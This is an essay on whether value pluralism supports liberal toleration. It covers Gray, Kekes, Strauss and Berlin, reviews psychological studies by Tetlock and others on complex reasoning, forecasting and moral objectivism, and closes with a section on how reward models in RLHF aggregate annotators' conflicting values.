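The institutions need not be liberal. The Ottoman Empire let recognised religious communities, called millets, apply their own law to their members. Gray counts this as toleration, although non-Muslims had a lower status and people had no recognised right to leave the community they were born into. He also defends Singapore, where the government limits people's choice of housing to prevent ethnic ghettos and, according to Gray, forbids missionary work. He thinks these policies have helped keep the peace.

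Alan Ryan, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 2001, replied that brutality and torture had sustained the Ottoman Empire for centuries. The empire crushed revolts in Greece and Bulgaria with great cruelty. Gray did not intend the whole empire as a model, but Ryan's reply shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether groups are at peace because they accept the terms or because they are afraid. Rossi (2017), in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?*, quotes the political theorist John Horton, who holds that the parties must find a modus vivendi in some sense acceptable, so that one side cannot impose it. That condition would rule out a settlement that a minority accepts only under threat of force. It is less clear whether it would rule out one that bishops and rabbis have accepted on behalf of people who never chose them.

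People may stop accepting the terms of a modus vivendi. In Gardels's *What Comes After Liberalism*, an article in the magazine Noema, Gray says that people can renegotiate these terms over time and that they may differ between countries. But people can hardly renegotiate if the government has closed their newspapers and banned their associations. A ruler could consult the heads of each community in private, as an Ottoman sultan might have done, but he would learn only what they chose to tell him. This is a good reason to believe Mehta (1997), who argues in *Pluralism After Liberalism* that under modern conditions any half-decent modus vivendi will look more liberal than Gray supposes.

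Rossi points out that once a government keeps the peace and protects people's basic interests, Gray has no further reason to prefer a liberal one, a consequence most liberals would dislike. If a movement wants to replace a working liberal government with a non-liberal one that meets this standard, Gray cannot object that the new government would be less legitimate. He could object that the change would be violent or would destroy a way of life people value, but those are reasons for leaving any tolerable government in place, including a non-liberal one.

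Gray also has to explain why groups should want peace if they care more about something else. He says that peace is not a supreme good either, and that the aim is to reconcile goods that conflict. He expects the rivalry between Christianity and Islam to end once believers accept pluralism, because he thinks they compete only over the mistaken claim that one way of life is right for everyone. Bacon objects that believers would have to give up a central part of their faith, which is the kind of transformation Gray attacks liberals for demanding. Elsewhere Gray denies that he wants to convert anybody. In that case, Christians and Muslims can make peace simply because war is terrible, which they can recognize without accepting pluralism.

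### Letting tradition decide

John Kekes, an American philosopher, used pluralism to defend conservatism in *The Morality of Pluralism* (1993) and *A Case for Conservatism* (1998). He agrees that no value overrides the others in every case, and he thinks liberals forget this when they put liberty, equality or rights first. When values conflict, he says, reasonable people ask which choice better serves their shared conception of a good life, which comes mostly from their traditions.

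Suppose a town has to decide whether shops may open on Sundays. Neither rest nor trade ranks above the other in the abstract. But if families there have kept Sundays quiet for generations and arranged their visits, meals and worship around that custom, they have a reason to keep the shops closed that a town without it lacks. Kekes still thinks every acceptable society must protect certain universal human needs, and that traditions may differ only beyond that point.

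Gray similarly argues that how far trade union law should favour collective action over the individual worker's freedom may depend on whether a society emphasises individualism or solidarity. In an earlier book, which Polanowska-Sygulska quotes, he extended the point to whole regimes. To defend his regime, an illiberal ruler need only say that his ranking of values belongs to a worthwhile way of life that could not survive without that ranking.

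Kekes's argument favours liberal government wherever that is the tradition, so a Dane can use it to defend a free press. A ruler elsewhere can use it only if he can say what his country's tradition is. China's past includes emperors and censors, but also the students who demanded "Mr Democracy" around 1919. Taiwan has inherited much of the same culture, and its voters have replaced the governing party several times since 2000. Applying the argument therefore requires someone to choose which parts of a tradition count, and in a one-party state the party usually makes that choice.

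The ruler's claim that his way of life could not survive without his policies is also a prediction, and he may be wrong. If he bans other ways of life, his subjects cannot find out whether they would have kept the traditional one by choice. Some traditions do need protection, such as a small language that children will stop speaking unless schools teach it. Protecting the language takes lessons and money, but it is hard to see why it would also require banning opposition parties.

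### Strauss's charge

Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher who taught in Chicago, thought that Berlin's view left no room for firm limits. In his 1961 essay on relativism, he noted that Berlin wanted some frontiers of liberty that nobody may ever cross, and that Berlin called this an absolute stand. Yet Berlin explained these frontiers by appeal to rules accepted for so long that they have become part of our idea of a normal human being. He also ended his lecture by praising those who recognise the "relative validity" of their convictions and still stand up for them. Strauss answered that if all convictions have only relative validity, so does the belief in individual liberty, and that Berlin could hold this belief as absolute only by giving up the claim that everything is relative.

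The charge is partly fair to the lecture's last page, but an "absolute" rule can mean either one that is valid for everyone or one that nothing ever outweighs. A pluralist who isn't a relativist can easily say that the rule against torture is valid for everyone, but it is harder for him to say that nothing could ever outweigh it, since he denies that any value comes first in every case. If he allows an exception for extreme emergencies, the rule is universal but not absolute in Strauss's second sense, and a frightened minister will be tempted to declare an emergency.

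Strauss's remedy was to return to natural right, a standard of justice that does not depend on what any society believes. Gray replied, as Bacon reports, that Strauss never gave a reason to accept this standard except that people need it to escape nihilism. Even if liberals need an absolute foundation, that need does not show that natural right can provide it.

### Do the limits exclude only atrocity?

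Berlin set two limits on what people may value, and they exclude different things. The wider one is the **human horizon**. An aim falls within it if others can understand how a human being could pursue it, even if they would never do so themselves. Berlin imagined people who worship trees only because they are made of wood, and said he would not know what they meant. But an inquisitor who burns heretics to save souls is intelligible, so this limit excludes baffling aims much more than cruel ones.

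The narrower limit is a **minimum of decency**. In his 1958 lecture Berlin said that governments break it when they punish people without trial or under retroactive laws, order children to denounce their parents, torture people, or massacre minorities. Gray's 1998 minimum rules out slavery and genocide but does not require the liberal freedoms of the press, religion or personal choice. He went further in *Two Faces of Liberalism*, where, according to Bacon, he named institutionalised torture, religious persecution and the humiliation of citizens among the universal evils. Gray also wrote there that any reasonably legitimate government today needs the rule of law, representative institutions and a way for citizens to remove it without violence.

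| Practice | Berlin's rules of 1958 | Gray's minimum of 1998 | Gray's standards of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massacring a minority | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Punishing people without trial | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Censoring the press | Not mentioned | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| One party that nobody can vote out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Gray's later standards are hard to reconcile with his other statements. In *Two Liberalisms of Fear*, published the same year, Gray (2000) called democracy only one of a range of legitimate regimes. He also praised Castro's Cuba for giving its worst-off citizens better basic medical care and schooling than the United States does. In *How do you like your liberalism*, Newey (2001) asks whether a legitimate state must provide all the basic goods or only some of them. If it must provide all of them, and one of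 them is a government that people can remove, Cuba does not meet the standard. If some are enough, a state might make up for torture with good hospitals, which Gray plainly does not accept.

Whichever list a pluralist adopts, it does not follow from the existence of many values. Ryan asks whether we would give up Athenian democracy if it turned out to have depended on slavery. A pluralist can say that the citizens' self-government was a real good and that the slaves' freedom would have been another. To condemn slavery everywhere, he has to add that no such gain justifies owning a person. Berlin and Gray both support their limits by appealing to what human beings have in common, and a monist could do the same.

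Bacon thinks Gray can't consistently add any such limit. If people interpret each value differently and reason can't settle who is right, they will also disagree about what counts as persecution. A missionary in Singapore may feel that a ban on preaching persecutes him, because his faith commands him to preach. This is a serious problem for the vaguer items on Gray's list, but not for the rule against massacre, because disagreement about borderline cases doesn't make the clear ones doubtful.

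The minimum can still grow to include courts, newspapers and elections. People who may not publish, organise or vote have few ways to stop a government that starts to torture prisoners, so anyone who takes the ban on torture seriously has a reason to want these institutions too. That reason depends on evidence about how governments behave, and some one-party states have gone decades without a massacre while some elected governments have committed one. The case against one-party rule is therefore weaker than the case against massacre, but Gray seems to have found it convincing when he wrote his standards in 2000.

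George Crowder wants a fuller list of universal goods. He replies to Gray that particular goods such as liberty and solidarity are incommensurable but whole societies are not, and that a society can do better or worse at providing those goods. Gray says much the same when he writes that pluralism is about the diversity of goods and evils, not of ways of life, but he disagrees with Crowder about whether comparing societies in this way favours liberal ones in general.

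Polanowska-Sygulska once made an objection to Crowder much like Weinstock's, that the existence of many values creates no duty to promote them. She withdrew it when he answered that he starts from the judgement that certain goods make any human life go better. She still thinks his account of these goods is too vague to support the elaborate theory he builds on it. His answer shows that his case for liberalism everywhere rests on what is good for human beings, not on how many goods there are.

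### Tolerance between states and within them

Governments now use arguments like Gray's in diplomacy. In March 2023 Xi Jinping proposed the Global Civilization Initiative at a meeting in Beijing between the Chinese Communist Party and foreign parties. The official English text calls for respect for the diversity of civilisations and for countries to "refrain from imposing their own values or models on others". It lists democracy and freedom among the common values of humanity, but adds that people in different civilisations understand these values differently. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal for an annual day of dialogue among civilisations, and in July 2025 China hosted an international ministerial meeting on the subject in Beijing.

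The initiative is a call for tolerance *between* states, meaning that governments do not force their values on one another. Tolerance *within* a state means that a government does not suppress its own people's beliefs and ways of life. A state can practise either without the other. Mill's Britain let its citizens argue about religion and politics while it ruled India by force, and a general who bans newspapers at home may have no wish to impose his values on other countries.

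China's government has been much less accommodating at home. In a 2013 internal directive, the party told officials to resist the promotion of constitutional democracy, civil society and "universal values". In 2022 the United Nations human rights office reported that the detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies. If the detentions were such crimes, the policy fails even a thin moral minimum, and appealing to the diversity of civilisations could not excuse it.

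The appeal also applies inside China. If outsiders should leave Chinese civilisation alone because many ways of life are valuable, then officials in Beijing have the same reason to leave a Uyghur village or an unregistered church alone. They can answer that the unity of the state matters more, but then they are weighing diversity against unity, and foreigners may do the same. They could instead base the initiative on sovereignty, the right of each state to run its own affairs. That would be consistent, but it would protect a state even if it allowed only one way of life.

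Berlin overlooked this difference when he first answered Gray. Polanowska-Sygulska recalls him telling her in 1995 that a society may live by a single ranking of values at home, but that if its members are pluralists they will take a liberal attitude to the rest of the world. He concluded that pluralism must imply liberalism. At most, his argument showed that such a society will be tolerant abroad. It could still prevent its own members from leaving its official church. In 1997 he wrote to her that Gray was "perfectly right" to deny a logical connection between pluralism and liberalism, though he still thought there was a psychological one.

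Gray worries that liberals who believe their institutions are best everywhere will treat all other governments as enemies. Some have, and he blames this belief for the invasion of Iraq. But Kant thought every state should have a republican constitution, and in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace he also said that no state may interfere by force in the constitution of another. He could hold both views because believing that a government is bad does not give outsiders the right to overthrow it. An invasion may kill thousands of people and leave a worse government behind, and the inhabitants have a claim to change their institutions themselves.

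"Imposing" values could mean invading a country, cutting off its trade, attaching conditions to a loan or publishing a report about its prisons. Pluralists have good reasons to oppose invasion and sometimes trade embargoes. If "imposing" also covers publishing the report, complying with the initiative would mean staying silent, and prisoners would lose one of the few ways outsiders can help them. Tolerance does not require silence, because a foreign government that publicly condemns Chinese censorship still tolerates it if it could impose sanctions but chooses not to.

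## Are people who recognise several values more tolerant and readier to change their minds?

Berlin conceded in 1997 that pluralism does not logically imply liberalism, but he still believed the two were psychologically connected. Alex Zakaras argues in *A Liberal Pluralism* that Berlin had mostly understood their connection this way, and he finds the idea in Berlin's 1959 lecture on Mill. On this reading, people who embrace pluralism are more likely to have empathy, imagination and openness to other ways of life, and these virtues typically make people tolerant. Zakaras thinks Berlin overstated his case in one late conversation by coming close to treating the connection as inevitable.

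James Fitzjames Stephen saw good on both sides of many conflicts and still defended absolute rule in India, but one exception does not refute a claim about most people. To test the claim properly, psychologists would have to ask people what they believe about the structure of value and then see how they treat those they disagree with. Nobody seems to have done exactly that. Researchers have instead studied how politicians reason about conflicting goals, how experts react when their forecasts fail, and whether voters who think moral questions have one right answer dislike their opponents more than other voters do.

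### Tetlock's value pluralism model

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, called his theory the "value pluralism model". As Tetlock, in *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons* (1984), explained, it begins with Milton Rokeach's idea that the main political movements of the twentieth century differ in how much they value freedom and equality:

| Movement | Freedom | Equality |
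|---|---|---|
| Democratic socialism | High | High |
| Laissez-faire capitalism | High | Low |
| Communism | Low | High |
| Fascism | Low | Low |

The model also assumes, following the psychologist Robert Abelson, that people deal with inconsistency in whatever way takes the least effort. Suppose a government proposes a heavy tax on inheritances, which would increase equality but leave parents less free to provide for their children. Someone who cares little about equality can easily dismiss the gain and focus on the loss, but someone who cares a great deal about both has to consider the tax's effects separately and find some way to balance them. Tetlock therefore predicted that people reason in more complex ways when they hold two conflicting values strongly and about equally.

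Tetlock's model uses "value pluralism" in a somewhat different sense from philosophers. A free-market conservative could believe that equality is a separate, irreducible value but give it little weight. A hedonist could care intensely about freedom and equality because she thinks both make people happy. Tetlock's model predicts that the hedonist will reason in a more complex way than the conservative, although she is the monist.

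To measure how people reason, Tetlock used integrative complexity. Coders read a paragraph and give it a score from 1 to 7, according to how many considerations it recognises and how far it connects them. These examples paraphrase remarks by British politicians:

| Score | What the coder finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One consideration and one rule | Britain has lived beyond its means and must tighten its belt |
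| 3 | Several considerations, not connected | The country needs limits on wages, but going all the way would be political suicide |
| 5 | Considerations with a simple connection | The opposition attacks the steel bill in public to please its supporters but helps to improve it in committee |
| 7 | Connections that depend on circumstances | No simple rule divides the budget between welfare and business, because much depends on the pound, trade and unemployment |

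The score does not measure whether the speaker is right. Tetlock pointed out that Karl Marx and Adam Smith both argued in highly complex ways for opposite conclusions. A high score is evidence that someone has weighed several considerations, but these need not be basic values. A follower of Bentham could score 7 by explaining how a tax would affect the happiness of different groups under different conditions, while a pluralist who said that liberty and loyalty both matter and then just picked one would score much lower.

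### What 89 members of Parliament said in private

Tetlock had already found that very conservative United States senators made less complex speeches than their colleagues. But a speech may show how a senator wants to sound rather than how he thinks, and the Senate had no socialists to compare with the conservatives. The political scientist Robert Putnam had better material from 1967, when he and two assistants interviewed 93 members of the British House of Commons, out of a random sample of 110, and promised them complete confidentiality. Some criticised their own parties and even themselves.

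Tetlock used 89 of the transcripts. He took ten paragraphs at random from each and gave them to coders who did not know where they came from or what he hoped to find. He grouped the politicians by party and by how much control they thought the state should have over the economy:

| Group | Members | View of the economy | Mean complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme socialists | 12 | State control of all major means of production | 2.17 |
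| Moderate socialists | 41 | Somewhat more state control, or no change | 3.07 |
| Moderate conservatives | 24 | Somewhat less state control, or no change | 2.65 |
| Extreme conservatives | 12 | Almost no state control | 1.97 |

The gap between the two extreme groups was small enough to be due to chance, but the other differences were not. The extreme socialists' low scores count against an older theory that right-wing politics attracts rigid thinkers. The difference between the two moderate groups counts against the idea that rigidity comes from extremism of any kind. Tetlock's model explains why the highest scores were a little to the left of centre, where he thought people valued freedom and equality about equally. Even the moderate socialists averaged only about 3, the score for noticing several considerations without connecting them.

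Tetlock inferred how much the politicians valued freedom and equality from their politics rather than asking them, so the study shows that the scores fit his model but not that balanced values caused them. *A Value Pluralism Model of Ideological Reasoning* (1986) partly addressed this. Tetlock asked students to rank a list of values and then write about issues that set two of them against each other, such as whether the CIA should be able to open citizens' mail in its search for spies. The students wrote in more complex ways when they had ranked both values highly and close together. This supports the link between conflicting values and complex reasoning, at least among students whose answers had no consequences for them.

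Power may also explain part of the pattern. Labour was in government in 1967, and governments have to defend unpopular trade-offs, while oppositions can just attack. Tetlock replied that the moderate conservatives, who were in opposition, had scored higher than the extreme socialists on the government's side. This only partly answers the objection. Deborah Gruenfeld's *Status, Ideology, and Integrative Complexity on the U.S. Supreme Court* (1995) found that both liberal and conservative justices wrote more complex opinions when they spoke for the majority than when they dissented. Peter Suedfeld's review of more than thirty years of research, *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), treats integrative complexity as the state of someone's thinking in a particular situation and discusses stress and official role as possible influences. A minister might therefore weigh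 many values in a quiet year but not in a crisis, when her opponents most need her tolerance.

The British study also compared complexity with a direct measure of tolerance. Putnam's team had rated each politician on a three-point scale for willingness to consider opinions unlike their own, and these ratings correlated with complexity at 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is strong for research of this kind, and means that each measure accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the other. However, both measures came from the same interviews, so a politician who remarked that the other side had a point would probably have scored higher on both.

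The rating also measures open-mindedness in conversation, which is different from tolerance. An MP might enjoy arguing about communism and still vote to ban the Communist Party, while a colleague who refused to discuss it might vote against the ban because he believed in free association. The correlation makes it more plausible that people who weigh several considerations are open to other views, but it does not show that they would tolerate their opponents.

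### Compromising with slavery

Tetlock, David Armor and Randall Peterson applied the model to the United States before the Civil War in *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America* (1994). They scored statements by prominent figures who took four positions on slavery:

| Group | Position | Mean complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Abolitionists | End slavery everywhere | 1.6 |
| Free-soil Republicans | Accept it in the South but keep it out of new territories | 2.5 |
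| Buchanan Democrats | Allow it in new territories | 2.2 |
| Defenders of slavery | Preserve and protect it | 1.6 |

The two middle groups had more conflicting values to balance. They weighed property rights, the rights of the states and peace at home against the threat that the slaveholders' power posed to free labour and republican government. The abolitionists put the evil of slavery before everything else. William Lloyd Garrison promised in the first issue of his newspaper, in 1831, "I will not equivocate".

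The scores fit Tetlock's model well, but they count against the idea that weighing more values makes people more humane, because the politicians who weighed more values were readier to compromise with slavery. In a sense they were also more tolerant, since a Republican who hated slavery but agreed to leave it alone in Georgia was tolerating something he objected to (though many Republicans doubted that the federal government had the power to abolish it there). His tolerance benefited slaveholders and harmed the people they enslaved. The Compromise of 1850, for example, had included a law that required northerners to help recapture people who had escaped.

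A pluralist can answer that someone who believes in a dozen basic values can still think that none of them came close to justifying slavery. Such a person might have sounded as blunt as Garrison and scored 1. That seems right, but then she could not have learned from pluralism alone when to stop weighing values against each other. The scores would not have helped her either, because abolitionists and defenders of slavery scored the same.

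*Churchill's Cognitive and Rhetorical Style* (Tetlock and Tyler, 1996) compared what Winston Churchill said in the 1930s about Nazi Germany and self-government for India with what his opponents said. Churchill was the less complex thinker in both debates. He recognised the danger of Hitler sooner than opponents who weighed more considerations, but he opposed Indian self-government with the same certainty. Tetlock had warned in 1984 that his research gave no reason to think complex reasoning leads to better policies.

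### Holding on to a belief after the evidence has gone

Readiness to change one's mind is easier to test when there is a right answer. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some students they had done very well and others they had done badly, and later explained that they had made up the results beforehand. The students who had been told they were good at the task still tended to think so.

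Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, found the same with a belief about other people. Some participants read about two firefighters whose records suggested that people who take risks do the job better, while others read the opposite. When the experimenters admitted that they had made the firefighters up, both groups largely kept their new theories. Participants held on more firmly if they had written down an explanation of why risk-taking should help or hurt, since they could still believe the explanation after losing the evidence.

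This gives some support to Berlin's fear of people with one theory that explains everything, since they can always find a reason. But the experimenters did not compare monists with pluralists, and ordinary students showed the effect without any grand theory. Simple changes in procedure also reduced errors of this kind. Tetlock (1983), in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, gave people the evidence in a murder case and found that what they read first influenced their verdicts too much, unless they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their decisions. Charles Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, found that telling people to be fair when they judged research on the death penalty did little good. Asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction did help, and the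 Catholic Church's devil's advocate works on much the same principle.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

In 1953 Berlin published an essay that divided writers into two kinds, after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Tetlock used the distinction in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In a questionnaire, he asked the experts, among other things, where they would place themselves between Berlin's two animals and whether they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right. The foxes made better forecasts. In a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock said that the hedgehogs did worst over the long term.

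Tetlock also tested how experts changed their minds. He asked them to estimate in advance how likely an event would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it would be if a rival view was correct. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, could then be used to work out how much each expert's confidence in their own view should change once the outcome was known.

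Suppose an expert on some dictatorship is 80 per cent confident that its ruler is secure and gives 20 per cent to the rival view that he is weak. She says that a coup within five years has a 20 per cent chance if he is secure and an 80 per cent chance if he is weak. The coup happens. Her confidence in her own view should now be

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5,

so it should fall by 30 points, from 80 per cent to 50. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, surprised foxes moved about 59 per cent of the prescribed distance and surprised hedgehogs only 19 per cent. In this example the results would be:

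| Who revises | Confidence before the coup | Confidence after it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who follows Bayes' theorem | 80% | 50% |
| Average fox | 80% | About 62% |
| Average hedgehog | 80% | About 74% |

In some of the exercises, the hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines the defences that experts use when their predictions fail. An expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could say that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded, or that he was right about everything except the timing. Such excuses are hard to give up because they are sometimes true.

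In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe "hedgehog" as their shorthand for the style of thinking with the worst forecasting record. Tetlock had identified the hedgehogs from the questionnaire, not from their forecasts, so the finding is not circular. Gardner and Tetlock were replying to the economist John Cochrane, who had defended hedgehogs. The hedgehogs' approach has some merit, because a simple principle can be very useful for some questions. Anyone who understands supply and demand can predict that a low enough limit on rents will cause a shortage of flats, but cannot use that principle to predict when a government will fall.

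A more serious difficulty is that Tetlock's hedgehogs have one big theory about how the world works, which is different from having one basic value. A Marxist historian may explain every war by economics and still care separately about liberty, equality and art. A follower of Bentham may value only pleasure but think that hundreds of things affect it and revise her views about them every week, which makes her both a fox and a value monist. Berlin's essay mixed the two ideas by describing foxes both as people who pursue many ends and as people who know many things. Tetlock's data cover only what people know, so they are good evidence that a single grand theory makes people slow to learn, but weak evidence about monism in either of the senses that matter to the political argument.

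Later research confirmed that good forecasters revise their beliefs. Tetlock ran one of several teams in a tournament with questions such as whether the president of Tunisia would flee abroad within a month. Econlib (2015) reports that commitment to updating one's beliefs was the best predictor of reaching the top 2 per cent, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Ungar and colleagues, 2020) found that forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate than those who made large ones.

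Even skilled forecasters can be hard to persuade when no event settles the question. In *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) brought together AI experts and expert forecasters who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity's survival this century. Both groups had incentives to understand the other side and share their best arguments, but neither changed its long-term estimate. This may have been reasonable, because an argument one has already considered is not new evidence. The groups did agree to name events before 2030 that would change their minds. The study also suggests that open-minded people may keep disagreeing for years, in which case they will need tolerance as much as anyone.

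### Is there only one right answer?

Other psychologists have asked whether people think morality is objective, meaning that an act is right or wrong whatever anyone believes about it. Their studies usually start from a disagreement, according to *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019), a review of several dozen of them. In an influential 2008 experiment, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants that someone else had denied a moral statement the participants agreed with, such as that it is bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday. Participants could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither was mistaken, or that they themselves might be. Goodwin and Darley counted only "surely mistaken" as a sign of objectivism.

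People give objectivist answers on some issues and not on others. In later studies with the same questions, the share of objectivist answers ranged from 5 to 85 per cent, depending on the statement. Psychologists call this mixture "metaethical pluralism", which is different from believing in several basic values.

People who give more objectivist answers tend to be less tolerant of those who disagree with them and less comfortable around them. Pölzler and Wright consider this one of the field's more reliable findings because several studies have replicated it. The replications they cite for intolerance come from Wright and her collaborators, but Goodwin and Darley found something similar for discomfort, and a Spanish team has since found a related effect in a national survey.

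*The dual nature of partisan prejudice* (Viciana, Hannikainen and Gaitán Torres, 2019) reports a survey of 1,051 Spanish adults from the autumn of 2018. Participants said how far they agreed with each of sixteen divisive statements, such as that abortion is morally wrong or that environmental standards should be relaxed for the sake of economic growth, and whether two people who disagreed about the statement could both be right. They then said how they would feel about having a supporter of their least-liked party as an in-law, a boss, a neighbour or their children's teacher, and answered the same questions about a supporter of the party they preferred. The gap between the two sets of answers was the measure of prejudice.

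Objectivists were slightly more prejudiced. With the other factors held constant, a participant one standard deviation more objectivist than another was about 0.10 standard deviations more prejudiced. The corresponding figure was 0.28 for disagreement with the other party and 0.31 for identification with one's own. Viciana and colleagues had also predicted that objectivism would matter more when the disagreement was larger, but it did not. This is surprising if objectivism causes prejudice by making opponents seem wrong about the facts, because larger disagreements should then strengthen the effect. Perhaps some other trait makes people both objectivist and wary of outsiders.

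If objectivism does cause intolerance, this is a problem for Berlin, because most value pluralists are objectivists and the studies would then favour the relativists. But the questions don't distinguish pluralists from relativists. A pluralist who thinks that neither clean rivers nor economic growth always comes first may well answer that both people in a disagreement can be right, and the researchers would count her as a relativist. Goodwin and Darley's categories have a similar problem. Mill thought that there are moral truths and that he might be wrong about them, but Goodwin and Darley would have counted the answer "I might be mistaken" as a sign of subjectivism.

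Pölzler and Wright list further doubts. A cultural relativist may say that the other person is surely mistaken because the two live in the same society and the relativist thinks its majority view decides the matter. Participants may also have no settled opinion on such an abstract question and pick the answer that sounds most sensible.

Prejudice is also different from intolerance. A father might hate the idea of his daughter marrying a supporter of the left-wing Unidos Podemos but defend the party's right to hold a rally outside his house. He would score high on prejudice even though he is tolerant. John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus proposed a better measure in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (1979). They let people name the group they liked least, then asked whether its members should be free to do things such as give speeches and hold rallies. This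 measures both the objection and the restraint that tolerance requires. Asking the same people whether all values reduce to one, or fit into one consistent order, would test Zakaras's claim far more directly than any of the studies described here.

### Openness to political pluralism

A questionnaire from New York University comes a little closer to measuring belief in value pluralism. In *Measuring Openness to Political Pluralism*, Shrout, Mogami and colleagues (2022) wrote 25 statements and tested them on three samples of Americans, of 400, 258 and 296 people. Most of the statements concern feelings and habits, such as annoyance at disagreement or willingness to discuss politics with opponents. One is about why people disagree: "there are many valid ways of thinking about these issues". Most people in the first sample agreed with it at least mildly, and the average answer was 3.93 out of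 5. A value pluralist would agree, but so would a relativist, or a monist who thinks nobody has found the right answer yet.

Political moderates were the most open. In the first sample, openness fell towards both ends of the political spectrum, and about twice as steeply on the right as on the left. This resembles Tetlock's result for British politicians, although the two studies measured different things more than fifty years apart.

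People who scored high on openness scored low on a separate scale of "dogmatic intolerance", with a correlation of −0.74 in the second sample. One statement on the intolerance scale is that if everyone thought about it, "they would hold the same opinions as I do", and Berlin attributed almost the same belief to rulers who force people to be free. But the correlation supports Berlin less strongly than its size suggests, because several of the openness statements are themselves about tolerance, for instance that other people's political views do not bother the respondent. Two questionnaires with similar statements are bound to give similar results. Shrout and colleagues also found that their scale was almost interchangeable with an older test of political open-mindedness.

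The connection with what people say they do is much weaker. Self-reported openness had a correlation of only about 0.2 with getting news from both sides or from balanced sources, and about the same with having family and friends who hold different political views.

### Which comes first?

None of these correlations shows that weighing several values makes people tolerant. Tetlock thought in 1984 that the influence probably ran both ways. Followers of an ideology with one supreme value may learn from it to see issues in black and white, but people who dislike ambiguity may also choose such an ideology because it spares them difficult trade-offs. He wanted studies that followed the same people over many years to see whether their values changed before their style of thinking did.

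Pölzler and Wright also suggest that objectivism and intolerance reinforce each other. Some experiments have tried to change people's views about objectivity directly, for example by making them feel disgust or reminding them of death, but it is less clear that those results can be replicated. Personality may also explain part of the pattern. People who are less open to new experiences give more objectivist answers, and in the survey by Shrout and colleagues, general open-mindedness correlated at 0.31 with openness to political pluralism. If someone's temperament makes him prefer single answers and distrust strangers, a course on Berlin might change what he says about values without making him more tolerant.

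## What does the dispute imply for combining many people's values in an AI system?

Millions of people who disagree about values use the same few chatbots, and the developer of each chatbot has to decide which answers it should give them. Most developers rely at least partly on a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it works:

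1. People called annotators see a question with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the **reward model**, to give every answer a single score that predicts the annotators' choices.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step usually assumes that the chance of people preferring answer X to answer Y depends only on the gap between their scores:

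chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent.

This works well when annotators are trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. If 73 per cent of them think one summary of a news article is more accurate than another, the other 27 per cent have probably misread something. But if the question is whether a doctor may help a dying patient end his life, the 27 per cent may have different values, and the formula treats them the same as careless readers.

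### Is a single score a form of monism?

Critics say that this method commits developers to monism whatever they believe about values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tested the charge on 94 research papers about making AI systems follow human values. They started from four very influential papers, collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and had two people classify each paper:

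| What the classifiers found | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| The paper does not define or describe values | 79% |
| It treats values as measurable | 90% |
| It uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| It bases values on principles instead | 9% |
| It tries to maximise a utility or reward | 87% |
| It does not say which group's values the AI should follow | 91% |

Smart and colleagues conclude that the usual methods imply that values are individual, unchanging and monist. Their counts show convincingly that researchers seldom explain what they mean by values. The counts are weaker evidence of monism, because a pluralist who trains a model on data also has to measure something. Two classifiers that judged directly whether papers were monist or pluralist agreed only 54 per cent of the time, not far above chance. Smart and colleagues also describe pluralism as recognising that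 values are culturally relative, a description Berlin and Galston would have rejected.

A reward model puts all answers on one scale, as Bentham did with pleasures. But an annotator may prefer one answer for its honesty and another, in a different conversation, for its kindness, and the model can learn to predict both choices. Its scores then reflect which answers people preferred overall, and this does not require honesty and kindness to be forms of the same thing. The method is closer to monism in the wider sense, because the scores always form one consistent ranking, even when the annotators' values do not.

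### A hundred people and three answers

A woman asks a chatbot what to do about her father, who can no longer live alone. Answer A is to move him into a care home. Answer B is to hire a nurse so that he can stay in his own house. Answer C is to give up her job and look after him herself. Of 100 annotators, 55 rank A first, B second and C third. The other 45 care most about keeping him at home, so they rank B first, C second and A third.

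| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, care home | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B, nurse | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C, give up work | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

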